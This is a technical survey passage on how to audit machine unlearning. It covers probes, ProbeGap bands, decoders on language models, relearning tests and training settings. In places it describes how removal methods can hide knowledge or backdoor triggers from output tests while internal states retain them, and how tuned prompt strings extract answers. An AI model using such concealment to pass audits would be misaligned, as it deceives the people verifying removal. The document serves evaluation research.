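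Let $f$ be the original model, and let $h_f(x)$ be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for an input $x$. Let $g$ be a retrained model with hidden numbers $h_g(x)$. It calculates its output by multiplying them by weights $V_g$ and adding constants $b_g$:

$$g(x)=V_g\,h_g(x)+b_g$$

Now build a third model, $\tilde g$, whose last hidden layer holds both lists side by side. Give the retrained model's numbers their usual weights and the original model's numbers a weight of zero. The output for any input is

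$$\tilde g(x)=V_g\,h_g(x)+0\cdot h_f(x)+b_g=g(x)$$

With single numbers, if $h_g=2$, $V_g=3$, $h_f=7$ and $b_g=0$, the output is 3 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 6, the same as it would be without the 7. The two models produce the same output for every input, so every score calculated from outputs is the same for both, including accuracy, KL divergence, forget quality, FADE and any membership attack that only queries the model.

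Yet $\tilde g$ still contains everything in the original's last hidden layer. Anyone who can read that layer can ignore $h_g$, apply to $h_f$ any probe that worked on the original model, and get the same results. An output test that passes the retrained model must also pass $\tilde g$, so passing it cannot prove that the old knowledge is gone.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, not that ordinary removal methods produce one. It also requires a design with room for the extra numbers. If the tester knows exactly how a model calculates its hidden numbers and lacks only the final weights, enough outputs can determine those weights. A simpler way to hide knowledge is to delete an image classifier's output for one class, which brings accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included this deletion among 14 ways of making a small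 network forget the handwritten digit 3. The deletion and almost all the other methods left accuracy on that digit at 0.6% or less, so a tester could not tell from the outputs which methods had changed the network internally. Yong and colleagues found that membership attacks also became less successful after SCRUB and SSD, the two methods that failed all six of the team's internal diagnostics.

Output tests can still disprove a claim that a model matches a retrained one. How reassuring a pass is depends on what kind of access people have. Someone who can only query $\tilde g$ cannot use the numbers behind the zero weights, so thorough output tests address much of the risk for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads the weights can read those numbers directly or train the zero weights to use them.

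## Reading knowledge from internal states: what score a probe should reach

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine its internal states as well as its outputs, and the usual tool for this is a probe. The tester freezes the model, runs labelled examples through it, and records the list of numbers $h_\ell(x)$ that layer $\ell$ produces for each input $x$. The tester then trains only the probe. A linear probe consists of a table of weights $W$ and some constants $b$, and it picks the answer $c$ with the highest score:

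$$\hat c(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\bigl(W\,h_\ell(x)+b\bigr)_c$$

Testers prefer linear probes because they can only weight and add the numbers they receive from a layer of the model. If such a simple calculation gives the right answer, the layer probably already contains information that makes the answer easy to find.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show where its answers come from. The probe may be using knowledge left over from the forget set. It may also be using general features, such as the shape of a wing against the sky, which would set airplanes apart even in a model that was never taught the word. Or it may have learned the answer during its own training, since the tester has to show it labelled examples.

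### Retrained models score far above chance

Yong and colleagues probed the CIFAR-10 classifiers that were meant to forget airplanes. They kept each network up to its last hidden layer and trained a new linear output layer on images from all ten classes. They then measured the percentage of airplanes it recognised, which would be 10% with random guessing.

| Model | Airplanes recognised by the model's own output | Airplanes recognised by the probe | Probe accuracy on the other nine classes |
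|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |

If the target score were chance, every model here would fail, including the retrained one. The probe scores 25 points higher on SSD and 38 points higher on POUR-P than on the retrained model, which is good evidence that airplanes are still easier to read from those two than they should be. The gap is only 9 points for UNSIR, which damages a model with specially made noise and then repairs it. But the probe could hardly recognise the other nine classes either, so UNSIR had mostly ruined the model.

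SCRUB scores within a point of retraining on the probe, although it failed all six of the team's calibrated diagnostics. POUR-P did best on those diagnostics and worst on the probe. A model can match retraining on one kind of test and not the other because the probe measures how easily one label can be read, while the diagnostics compare how the models arrange whole sets of images and in which direction removal moved them. The probe experiment also gives only one retrained score, so SCRUB's one-point difference can't be compared with the variation among retrained models.

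In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found even higher scores for retrained models. They trained their networks from scratch, removed different classes in turn, and scored the probes on test images. The table shows how often the probe recognised the removed classes.

| Dataset and classes removed | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
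| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% |

Gao and colleagues explain this by transfer. A network that has learned to tell ships, trucks and birds apart already has most of the features needed to recognize airplanes, and the probe only has to link those features to the label. Removing more classes leaves fewer useful features to transfer, especially when related classes are removed together, as in the ten-class CIFAR-100 test.

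The 85.2% is odd, because never having seen a class can't make a model know it better. The probe probably applied the new label too freely, correctly labeling more images of the removed class but mislabeling many from the other classes. In the retrained models, its accuracy on the other classes was 1.9 points lower than the models' own, whereas in the original it was almost the same. That gap is about 190 of the 9,900 test images in those classes, and the removed class has only 100 images. A tester should therefore always report the probe's accuracy on retained classes too.

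### Why one study found 45% and the other 77%

Both teams used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, yet the probe scores for their retrained models differ by 32 points. Yong and colleagues removed only airplanes, started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, and scored the probe on the forgotten training images. Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, started from random weights, and used new images. The starting weights and images probably don't explain Yong and colleagues' lower score, because training on CIFAR-100 first should give the model more general features, and a probe usually does better on images it was trained on.

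The choice of class and the way the probe was trained may both matter. The first team's probe lost only 0.5 points on the other nine classes compared with the retrained model's own output, while the second team's lost 4.3 points. So the first probe may have been less likely to assign the new label. It was trained for ten passes through the data with a small step size, which may not have been enough. Settling this would require running both probes on the same models.

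Gao and colleagues' results show that the score depends heavily on the probe. They also tried a simpler rule, which assigns each image to the class whose average internal state is nearest. On the same retrained CIFAR-10 models, this rule correctly classified only 47.1% of images from the removed class, compared with 77.4% for the linear probe. A target score from one paper therefore does not apply to another paper's probe.

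The difference from the retrained model's score is more stable across studies than the raw score, at least for SCRUB. SCRUB's probe accuracy was 46.0% in one study, 0.9 points above the retrained model, and 74.8% in the other, 2.6 points below it.

### How a class disappears from the output but not from the layer below

Some methods leave the probe's accuracy almost unchanged. One of them, Random-label, trains the model to give wrong labels to the forget set. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it reduced the model's accuracy on the removed class to 0%, but the probe's accuracy on that class was still 92.5%. When they followed one such removal step by step, the model's output accuracy fell sharply within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

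The reason lies in the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the internal states for class $k$ cluster around an average $\mu_k$, and the output layer's weights for that class, $w_k$, point in the same direction. Gao and colleagues worked out what gradient ascent on the class, combined with normal training on the others, does to these weights if the clusters stay where they are:

$$w_k^{\text{unlearned}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

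The weights now point the opposite way. If $\mu_k$ has length 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, an image at the centre of the airplane cluster gets an airplane score of −0.8, and the model predicts another class. But the cluster hasn't moved, so a probe only needs new weights that point along $\mu_k$ to identify it again.

The derivation assumes perfectly tidy clusters and fixed hidden layers, so Gao and colleagues checked it by letting the removal methods change only the output layer. This left every hidden layer identical to the original model's. With Random-label, the model still scored 0% on the removed class, and it scored 93.4% on the others, compared with 92.9% when the method could change the whole network.

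Gao and colleagues tie the output weights to the class averages during removal, so that the method can't succeed just by changing the direction of those weights. Combined with UNSIR, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the removed class from 85.3% to 31.2% and barely affected the other classes, although the model itself still recognised 12.9% of the removed class. Gao and colleagues count a score below the retrained model's 77.4% as an improvement. If the claim is that data was deleted, such a score is over-forgetting, because a model trained without the class would score higher. But a developer removing a dangerous skill may want the lower score, since the features that help a probe could also help an attacker.

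### ProbeGap: a band of retrained models at every layer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn the comparison with retraining into a measure called *ProbeGap*. They apply the same probe to several retrained models and to the unlearned model $f$. At layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{ProbeGap}_\ell(f)=\bigl|\,\mathcal R_\ell(f)-\bar{\mathcal R}_\ell\,\bigr|$$

where $\mathcal R_\ell(f)$ is the probe's score on $f$ and $\bar{\mathcal R}_\ell$ is its average on the retrained models. They report the gap together with the range of the retrained scores, which forms the band. Because the formula drops the sign, a tester should also state whether the model is above or below the band.

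One experiment removed the cat class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The probe was a new output layer fitted to all ten classes with an exact formula, so its training could not have been stopped too early. The gaps below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Cats recognised by the model's own output | Cats recognised by the probe | ProbeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% | 19.3 |
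| Five retrained models | 0% | 65.8% (64.6% to 67.2%) | – |
| Further training on retained images | 7.2% | 83.3% | 17.5 |
| SalUn | 0% | 87.6% | 21.8 |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0% | 65.8 |

SalUn retrains the weights that matter most to the forget set, using random labels. It scores far above the band, so it has hidden the cats from the model's output without making them harder to detect in its internal states. The projection edit deletes the directions that best separate cats from other images. It gives the lowest possible score, but it is the furthest from retraining. The probe finds none of the cats after this edit, while it should find about two thirds of them in a model that was never trained on cats, so anyone who runs the probe could tell that someone had removed them.

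A score inside the band means only that this probe detected no difference at this layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used several probes to test classifiers that were meant to forget the handwritten digit 3. One method, which pushes many weights towards zero, scored 94.9% when they fitted a new output layer, inside the band of 94% to 96%. When they then fitted a linear map from its internal states to the original model's, 86.3% of the 3s were recognisable, compared with 47% to 71% for retrained models. No approximate method scored inside the band on every probe. The first probe was also a weak test, because the original model scored only 97.5%, leaving about two points between full knowledge and none.

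With only five retrained models, a score just outside the band means little, but gaps of 17 points or more are much too large to be due to chance.

### Why one layer isn't enough

The backdoor experiments show that the verdict can change between layers. The table below covers the blended-noise trigger and the edit to the last hidden layer. The probe was again a new output layer, fitted to training data that included the poisoned images. The scores are how often the probe assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

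| Where the probe reads | Original model | Model trained without poisoned images | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second of four blocks | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| After the third block | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Last hidden layer, before the edit | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Last hidden layer, after the edit | 100% | 58% | 39% |

The clean model had never seen the trigger, yet the probe made the attack work between 58% and 80% of the time. The clean model's features were good enough for the probe to learn the trigger from the poisoned images. A tester who expected a score near zero would wrongly conclude that the clean model had a backdoor.

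A tester who read only the edited layer would see 39%, well below the clean model, and might decide the edit had gone too far. Just before that layer, the score is 100%, far above the clean model, so the trigger is still there. The clean model's score also changes, from 80% in the earlier layer to 58% in the last, so the band has to be measured separately at each layer.

Information that a linear probe misses at one layer can also become readable at the next. After one edit to the digit classifiers, a linear probe explained only 1.4% of the variation between 3s and other digits at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later. The layer in between isn't linear, so it can change the information into a form that a linear probe can use.

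### The same comparison in a federated audit

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same cases. They send internal states, rather than raw data, to the organisation that holds the labels. Other people therefore routinely see those states, so what a probe can read from them matters in practice.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, audited removal methods in this setting with a probe that separates the forgotten class from everything else. Their *forgetting gap* is the unlearned model's probe accuracy minus the retrained model's. It is essentially ProbeGap with the sign kept, though they used averages over three seeds instead of a band. The retrained models scored between 54% and 83% on the six datasets where they analysed the gap, compared with about 50% for guessing.

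On chest X-rays, a method called Boundary Unlearning reduced the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. The probe scored 94.7%, compared with 79.2% for the retrained model. Percentages near 100% make such differences look smaller than they are. If the two groups of internal states form equally sized normal clouds with spread $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, the best linear probe has an accuracy of

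$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 79.2% then corresponds to centres about 1.6 spreads apart, and 94.7% to about 3.2. On this simplified picture, the forgotten class stands out twice as much as it should.

A small gap can come from damage to the model rather than successful unlearning. When Yu and colleagues ran Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 4.4 points after one pass to 0.6 after twenty, while the model's accuracy on the retained classes fell from 79.2% to 21.8%. The 0.6 is also too small to interpret, since the retrained score differed by 0.5 points between two of their comparisons (82.8% and 83.3%).

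Probes of this kind don't help when the forget set is a random sample. When 5% or 10% of the images were removed at random, every model scored close to 50%, including those that had only been trained further on retained data. Unlike showing an airplane, being in the forget set isn't a visible property of an image, so the probe has nothing to detect. The per-example membership tests are a better choice for such a request.

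### Checking that the probe hasn't learned the answers itself

A retrained reference corrects for general features and for what the probe itself learns, as long as the tester uses the same probe throughout. But if the probe is powerful enough to get everything right on both models, their scores will match regardless of what the models know. A few controls that take less compute than retraining can reveal this problem.

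One comparison is to shuffle the labels. For a birthplace probe, the tester gives each person a random city and trains the probe again. The model can't have learned these made-up pairs, so any success on them comes from the probe. If each internal state has 4,096 numbers and the tester has only 48 people, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of cities exactly.

Testing the probe on people it wasn't trained on, as Kaleem did, rules out that kind of success. The probe can learn from other people how the model represents a city, but it has to get each test person's city from the model. This safeguard has no equivalent for a forgotten image class, because the tester can hold back individual pictures of airplanes but still has to train the probe on other pictures labeled as airplanes. This probably explains much of why retrained image classifiers score so high.

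Another control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its internal states still carry traces of the input. For instance, a surname may leave a pattern that a probe can link to a country. The probe's score on this network therefore shows how much it can get from the question alone. That score is a poor target for an unlearned model, which should retain its language ability and much of its general knowledge.

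The invented scores below are for a probe that chooses among twelve cities.

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model, people in the probe's training set | 100% |
| The same people with shuffled cities | 100% |
| Unlearned model, new people | 31% |
| Random network, new people | 15% |
| Retrained model, new people | 27% |
| Guessing | 8% |

The probe also scores 100% with shuffled cities, so that score isn't evidence of knowledge. The 31% is nearly four times chance, but a retrained model gets 27% from names and general knowledge. The remaining 4 points might be residual knowledge, but with 200 new people the standard error of the 31% alone is more than 3 points. Without the retrained model, the tester could compare only with the random network and would report a difference of 16 points.

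### Trained decoders in language models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Leak@k, applies probing to language models on a much larger scale. The team trained a decoder at each layer to convert that layer's internal state into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary, so the decoder can generate free-form answers. Each decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, trains on part of the forget set, and then answers questions from the rest.

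On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders recovered substantial information from models that appeared, judging by their outputs, to have forgotten it. These included models treated with RMU, which had looked robust when earlier researchers used linear probes on multiple-choice questions. A removal method can disrupt the ranking of four options without destroying the information needed to write the answer.

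One MUSE question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three unlearned models gave other years, but a decoder at layer 28, a few layers before the end, produced 2005 for all three.

The decoder is a far more powerful probe than a small classifier. For Llama-2-7B, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), whereas a linear probe with four options has about 16,000. It is therefore essential to test the decoder on held-out questions. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, and the answer to one may reveal the answer to another, so all the questions about an author should be on the same side of the split.

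Reisizadeh and colleagues define leakage by how well the decoder's answer matches the correct one. The definition includes no reference model, so the implied target is zero. Zero is too strict for MUSE, where even the retrained model's ordinary answers about the forgotten articles scored 33.1 out of 100. For example, newspapers everywhere covered Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, so a model retrained without the article could still work out the year of the stag party.

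The experiment shows that someone with the weights and some training examples can extract these answers. To show that the answers remained in the model after the removal, a tester would have to train the same decoders on a model retrained without the removed data and compare the scores. TOFU and MUSE include such a model, so this comparison is practical. WMDP doesn't, so its results support only the conclusion that the answers can be extracted.

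The same paper uses information theory to explain how an answer can be present inside a model and almost absent from its output. Let $S$ be the sensitive content of the answer and $R$ the internal state. Reisizadeh and colleagues choose a direction $v$ and split the state into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S+\zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average state, $\mu_S$ is the part along $v$ that depends on the answer, $\zeta$ is noise along $v$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything in other directions. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly the output layer reacts to a shift along $v$. If $Z$ is the next word fragment and $C$ is the text so far, then under their assumptions

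$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed, $N(\mu_S)$ equals its variance. With a variance of 3, noise of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the internal state carries at least 1 bit about the answer, enough to settle a yes-or-no question, while the output carries at most 0.04 bits. A removal method can make $\varepsilon$ tiny by changing only the output layer.

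The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the text the model has read. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's set-up, in which that text completely determines the internal state. The result is better read as an illustration of what can happen than as a measurement of real models. Like the experiment, the theorem also doesn't account for the information about the answer that a retrained model's internal states carry. A tester needs the difference in information between the two models. Subtracting one lower bound from the other wouldn't give that difference, so the tester would have to estimate the information in each model separately.

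Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a removal method, PARS, which trains the model to defeat decoders at several layers at once. After PARS, the layer-28 decoder returned "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the question about the year of the party. This counts as a success by the paper's measure because the correct year is gone. But a model that didn't know the date would probably have guessed a year, so the strange answer may indicate over-forgetting or damage to that layer. Because PARS trains against the same kind of decoder that the test uses, a low score is also weak evidence that a different probe would fail.

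## Measuring how fast knowledge returns: relearning tests and their controls

A relearning test trains the model on a short lesson and measures how quickly the removed knowledge comes back, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied his own memory with the same idea, called the savings method. He measured how much less time he needed to learn a list of nonsense syllables the second time. For AI models, the test also imitates a real risk, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further.

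Relearning speed alone is hard to interpret. If a model regains its old score in 20 training steps, it may still have had the knowledge in its weights, or it may have learned it from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning tests.

### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

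A retrained model can supply the baseline. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines *relearn time* as the number of epochs, or passes through the lesson, that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forget set. Waiting for the exact original score can mislead, because a model may get close quickly and then take very long over the last point. The *anamnesis index* (AIN) therefore stops the clock once the model comes within a margin of $\alpha$ percent of the original accuracy. It then divides by the time a retrained model needs to get equally close:

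$$\mathrm{AIN}=\frac{r_\alpha(\text{unlearned model})}{r_\alpha(\text{retrained model})}$$

Suppose the original model scores 80% and the margin is 5%, so the target is 76%. A model retrained without the data takes 40 epochs to reach it. An unlearned model that takes 8 epochs has an index of 0.2, which suggests that much of the knowledge survived. If it takes 42 epochs, the index is 1.05, about what a successful removal should give. If it takes 120, the index is 3, so it learns the data more slowly than the retrained model. An index of 3 is no better than an index of 1, because the removal may have damaged the model or made this kind of training less effective.

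The index also depends on each model's starting score. A retrained model might learn enough from the retained data to score 35% before the lesson, while the unlearned model starts at 5%. The unlearned model has to improve more to reach the same score, so its index could exceed 1 even if it still has some of the knowledge. A tester should report the starting scores too.

### Relearning airplanes from five photographs

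Yong and colleagues ran a relearning test on the CIFAR-10 classifiers that were meant to forget airplanes. They trained each model on five images from the forget set and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test images. POUR-D is related to POUR-P, and Amnesiac is another removal method that had brought accuracy on airplanes to 0%.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
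|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 35.9% to 57.7% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79.1% to 82.6% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 76.8% to 78.0% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Dividing these epochs by the retrained models' gives an index of 0.5 to 0.8 for SSD, about 0.3 for POUR-D and about 0.1 for SCRUB. Judged by speed alone, SCRUB is by far the worst method, but its accuracy on the other nine classes was 0%, so it was probably labelling almost everything as an airplane. When the relearning data contains only airplanes, that label is always correct, and a model can learn to give it without knowing anything about airplanes.

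The retrained models had probably shifted partly in the same direction, since they misclassified at least 42% of the other images by the time they recovered. If recovery also required 75% accuracy on the other classes, none of the retrained models would have recovered, but all three SSD runs and two of the POUR-D runs still would have. Taking retained accuracy into account therefore strengthens the case against SSD and POUR-D and removes most of the case against SCRUB.

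The samples are small, but the difference for SSD is unlikely to be luck. If SSD were no different from retraining and all 13 runs were independent, the three SSD runs would finish ahead of all ten retrained ones once in 286 times. The range of "44 to 48 epochs" covers only the seven retrained models that reached 90%, and leaves out the three that never did.

Amnesiac's failure to recover doesn't show that its knowledge of airplanes is gone. When the same team fitted a new output layer to the model as a probe, it recognised 74.7% of the airplanes, compared with 45.1% for the retrained model. The probe was trained on thousands of airplane pictures, while the relearning test used five, so relearning with more pictures might have given a different result.

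### Two image generators with opposite results

A comparison with retraining can also come out differently for the same removal methods on different data. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed the handwritten digit 1 from one image generator and male faces from another. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images and did the same to a model trained only on the retained data. Their score compares how much the share $p$ of generated images showing the forgotten class changed in each:

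$$\frac{\lvert p_{50}-p_0\rvert_{\text{unlearned}}}{\lvert p_{50}-p_0\rvert_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The score measures how much is recovered, while the anamnesis index measures how long recovery takes, so the two run in opposite directions. A score above 1 means the unlearned model recovered more easily than the retrained one.

| Removal method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
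| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |

With every method, the class was harder to bring back on digits than it was for the retrained model to learn, but easier on faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that resistance to relearning depends strongly on the dataset, although the face generator was also a much larger model, so the data may not be the only cause.

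Each score comes from one run and 128 generated images. The published ratios are consistent with whole numbers of images, with gains on digits of 30 for UNO and 111 for the retrained model, and gains on faces of 95 for UNO and 70 for the retrained model. The gap between UNO and UNO-S on digits is therefore two images, which is too small to be meaningful. The 25-image gap between UNO and the retrained model on faces is too large to attribute to random variation in the generated images, but a second training run could still change it.

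These counts also show how much a model learns from the relearning pictures alone. About 29% of the original generator's faces were male. After 20 pictures of men, the share rose by about 55 percentage points even in the retrained model, so it produced a far larger share of male faces than the original. Without the retrained model, a tester would have attributed all of UNO's gain to returning knowledge. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on digits, but it had ruined the generator, whose images were no longer recognisable.

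### When the lesson teaches the answers

Language models can learn from a test in less obvious ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no earlier knowledge of TOFU's invented authors to recover. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly.

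Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. If the right option tends to be the most detailed one, a model can learn to pick it without knowing anything about the author. They describe the questions as about distinct people, but there are ten per author. If the split put questions about the same author on both sides, some of the gain could also come from related questions. Whatever the cause, an unlearned model's gain after such a lesson is evidence of hidden knowledge only where it exceeds the gain of a model that was never taught the facts.

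Even a prompt can carry information into a model. One kind of attack searches for a string of 100 tokens (word fragments) that raises the model's score when placed before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. The attacked model got 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions right. Those answers take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the string has room for all of them.

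This calculation shows only how much a string could hold. The attackers had tuned theirs on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted to them, tuned a string on that model, and added the string before the same questions when testing the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from the overfitted model, or it may have drawn out knowledge the original model already had. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

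The answer format also affects the result, so a tester who tries only one format can miss knowledge or overstate it. After relearning, the unlearned models tended to regain the original's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when they picked a letter. The recovery was much less complete when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. A tuned string likewise gave 53.9% accuracy with letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Shone and Dunlap had found the reverse in models that had relearned nothing: the full answers revealed knowledge that the choice of letter did not.

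Feng and colleagues recommend that testers put as little information as possible into the model, disclose how much they allowed, and test every format in which people will use the model. They cite an earlier result that follows the first recommendation. A model treated with RMU went from 29.9% to 62.4% on the biology questions after training on a very small amount of retained material, close to the original model's 64.4%. That material is too short to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model.

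### Teaching some facts and testing others

A more general solution, which Kaleem also uses, is to leave the tested facts out of the retraining data. Deeb and Roger divide the forget set into facts $T$, which the model trains on, and facts $V$, which it doesn't. They choose independent facts, so that knowing $T$ doesn't help in guessing $V$. If training on $T$ also brings back $V$, the knowledge of $V$ must have already been in the weights. This can happen because the removal method treated $T$ and $V$ alike, so training that undoes the hiding of $T$ may also undo the hiding of $V$.

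Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after removal. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 rather than 1948, the final weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on $V$ serves as a practical substitute.

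The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three contained knowledge from the model's main training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model. Each lesson had 628 questions and each test had 157, and they repeated the procedure with a different split. They also put the original model through the same lesson and calculated

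$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

For the three sets of facts from the main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every removal method that largely preserved the model's other abilities. For the birthdays, the rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods (gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and training on wrong answers).

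Like the relative drop, these percentages need correcting for chance, which is 25% here. If the original model scores 60% after the lesson, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%. That is 27.8 points above chance, compared with the original's 35, so the corrected rate is 79% and most of the knowledge still came back.

The correction matters more for the birthdays, for which the researchers ran the kind of control that Phi-1.5 provided for TOFU. They gave the lesson to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy of no more than about 35%. That is within a few points of 31.2%, and the test's margin of error is up to 5.5 points, so the two methods may have removed the birthdays almost completely.

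A method that works on invented facts may therefore fail on older knowledge, and Deeb and Roger recommend testing on facts from the main training. Yu and colleagues found that models were usually slowest to lose the refusals they had learned last, but they measured how quickly a removal takes effect. The birthday test measures whether a removal lasts, so the two results need not conflict. With only one set of taught facts, it is too early to say how general the difference is.

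A low recovery rate is informative only if the test can detect hidden knowledge. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden birthdays. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and ran the removal on the second half alone, so the knowledge stayed in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on the ones to be kept. After training on $T$, accuracy on $V$ rose to 83%.

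The test can still miss knowledge. If a removal method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent pieces. Researchers still use it for facts. In 2026, for example, Xiao and colleagues trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%.

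Giving the same lesson to an original model and to one that was never taught the material sets both ends of a scale like Kaleem's. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy on $V$ before the lesson | Accuracy on $V$ after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 62% |
| Never taught the facts | 27% | 45% |

The unlearned model gained 32 points, but the never-taught model, which had nothing to recover, gained 18. The recovery rate is 62/82, or 76%, but it falls to (62 − 45)/(82 − 45), or 46%, with the never-taught model as the zero point. The 18-point gain would also be a sign that $T$ and $V$ are not independent, as happened with TOFU.

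### How training settings change the verdict

Unlike a simple quiz, a relearning test requires the tester to choose a learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights), a limit on the number of steps, and a score that counts as recovery. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate by a factor of thirty for nine unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biology questions. They stopped training when a model passed 60% or after about 510 steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

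| Model | Score before training | Score when training stopped, smallest rate | Steps, second-smallest rate | Steps, largest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 60.7% | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 33 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 66 | 46 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 63 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 40 | 33 |
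| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 73 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 223 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 | 66 |

At the smallest rate, seven of the nine unlearned models never reached 60%, and TAR hardly improved. All nine reached 60% at the largest rate, within an average of 20 to 66 steps. A tester who had tried only the smallest rate could have reported that most of these methods resist relearning.

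The choice of target matters just as much. At the smallest rate, seven models resist relearning if recovery means reaching 60%, five if it means 50%, and only two, GradDiff and TAR, if it means 45%. A tighter limit on steps can make more methods look resistant. At the second-smallest rate, five would look resistant if training stopped after 50 steps, although nearly all their runs passed 60% soon afterwards.

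The ranking of the methods changes less than the verdict. ELM always recovers fastest or ties for fastest, and TAR is always among the slowest. Between them, RepNoise resists slightly better than SimNPO at the smallest rate, clearly worse at the next, and about equally at the largest. Some apparent changes come only from averaging. GradDiff's average of 223 steps has a spread of 248, which fits two runs of about 80 steps and one that never reached the target. A median, or a count of the runs that missed the target, would describe such results better.

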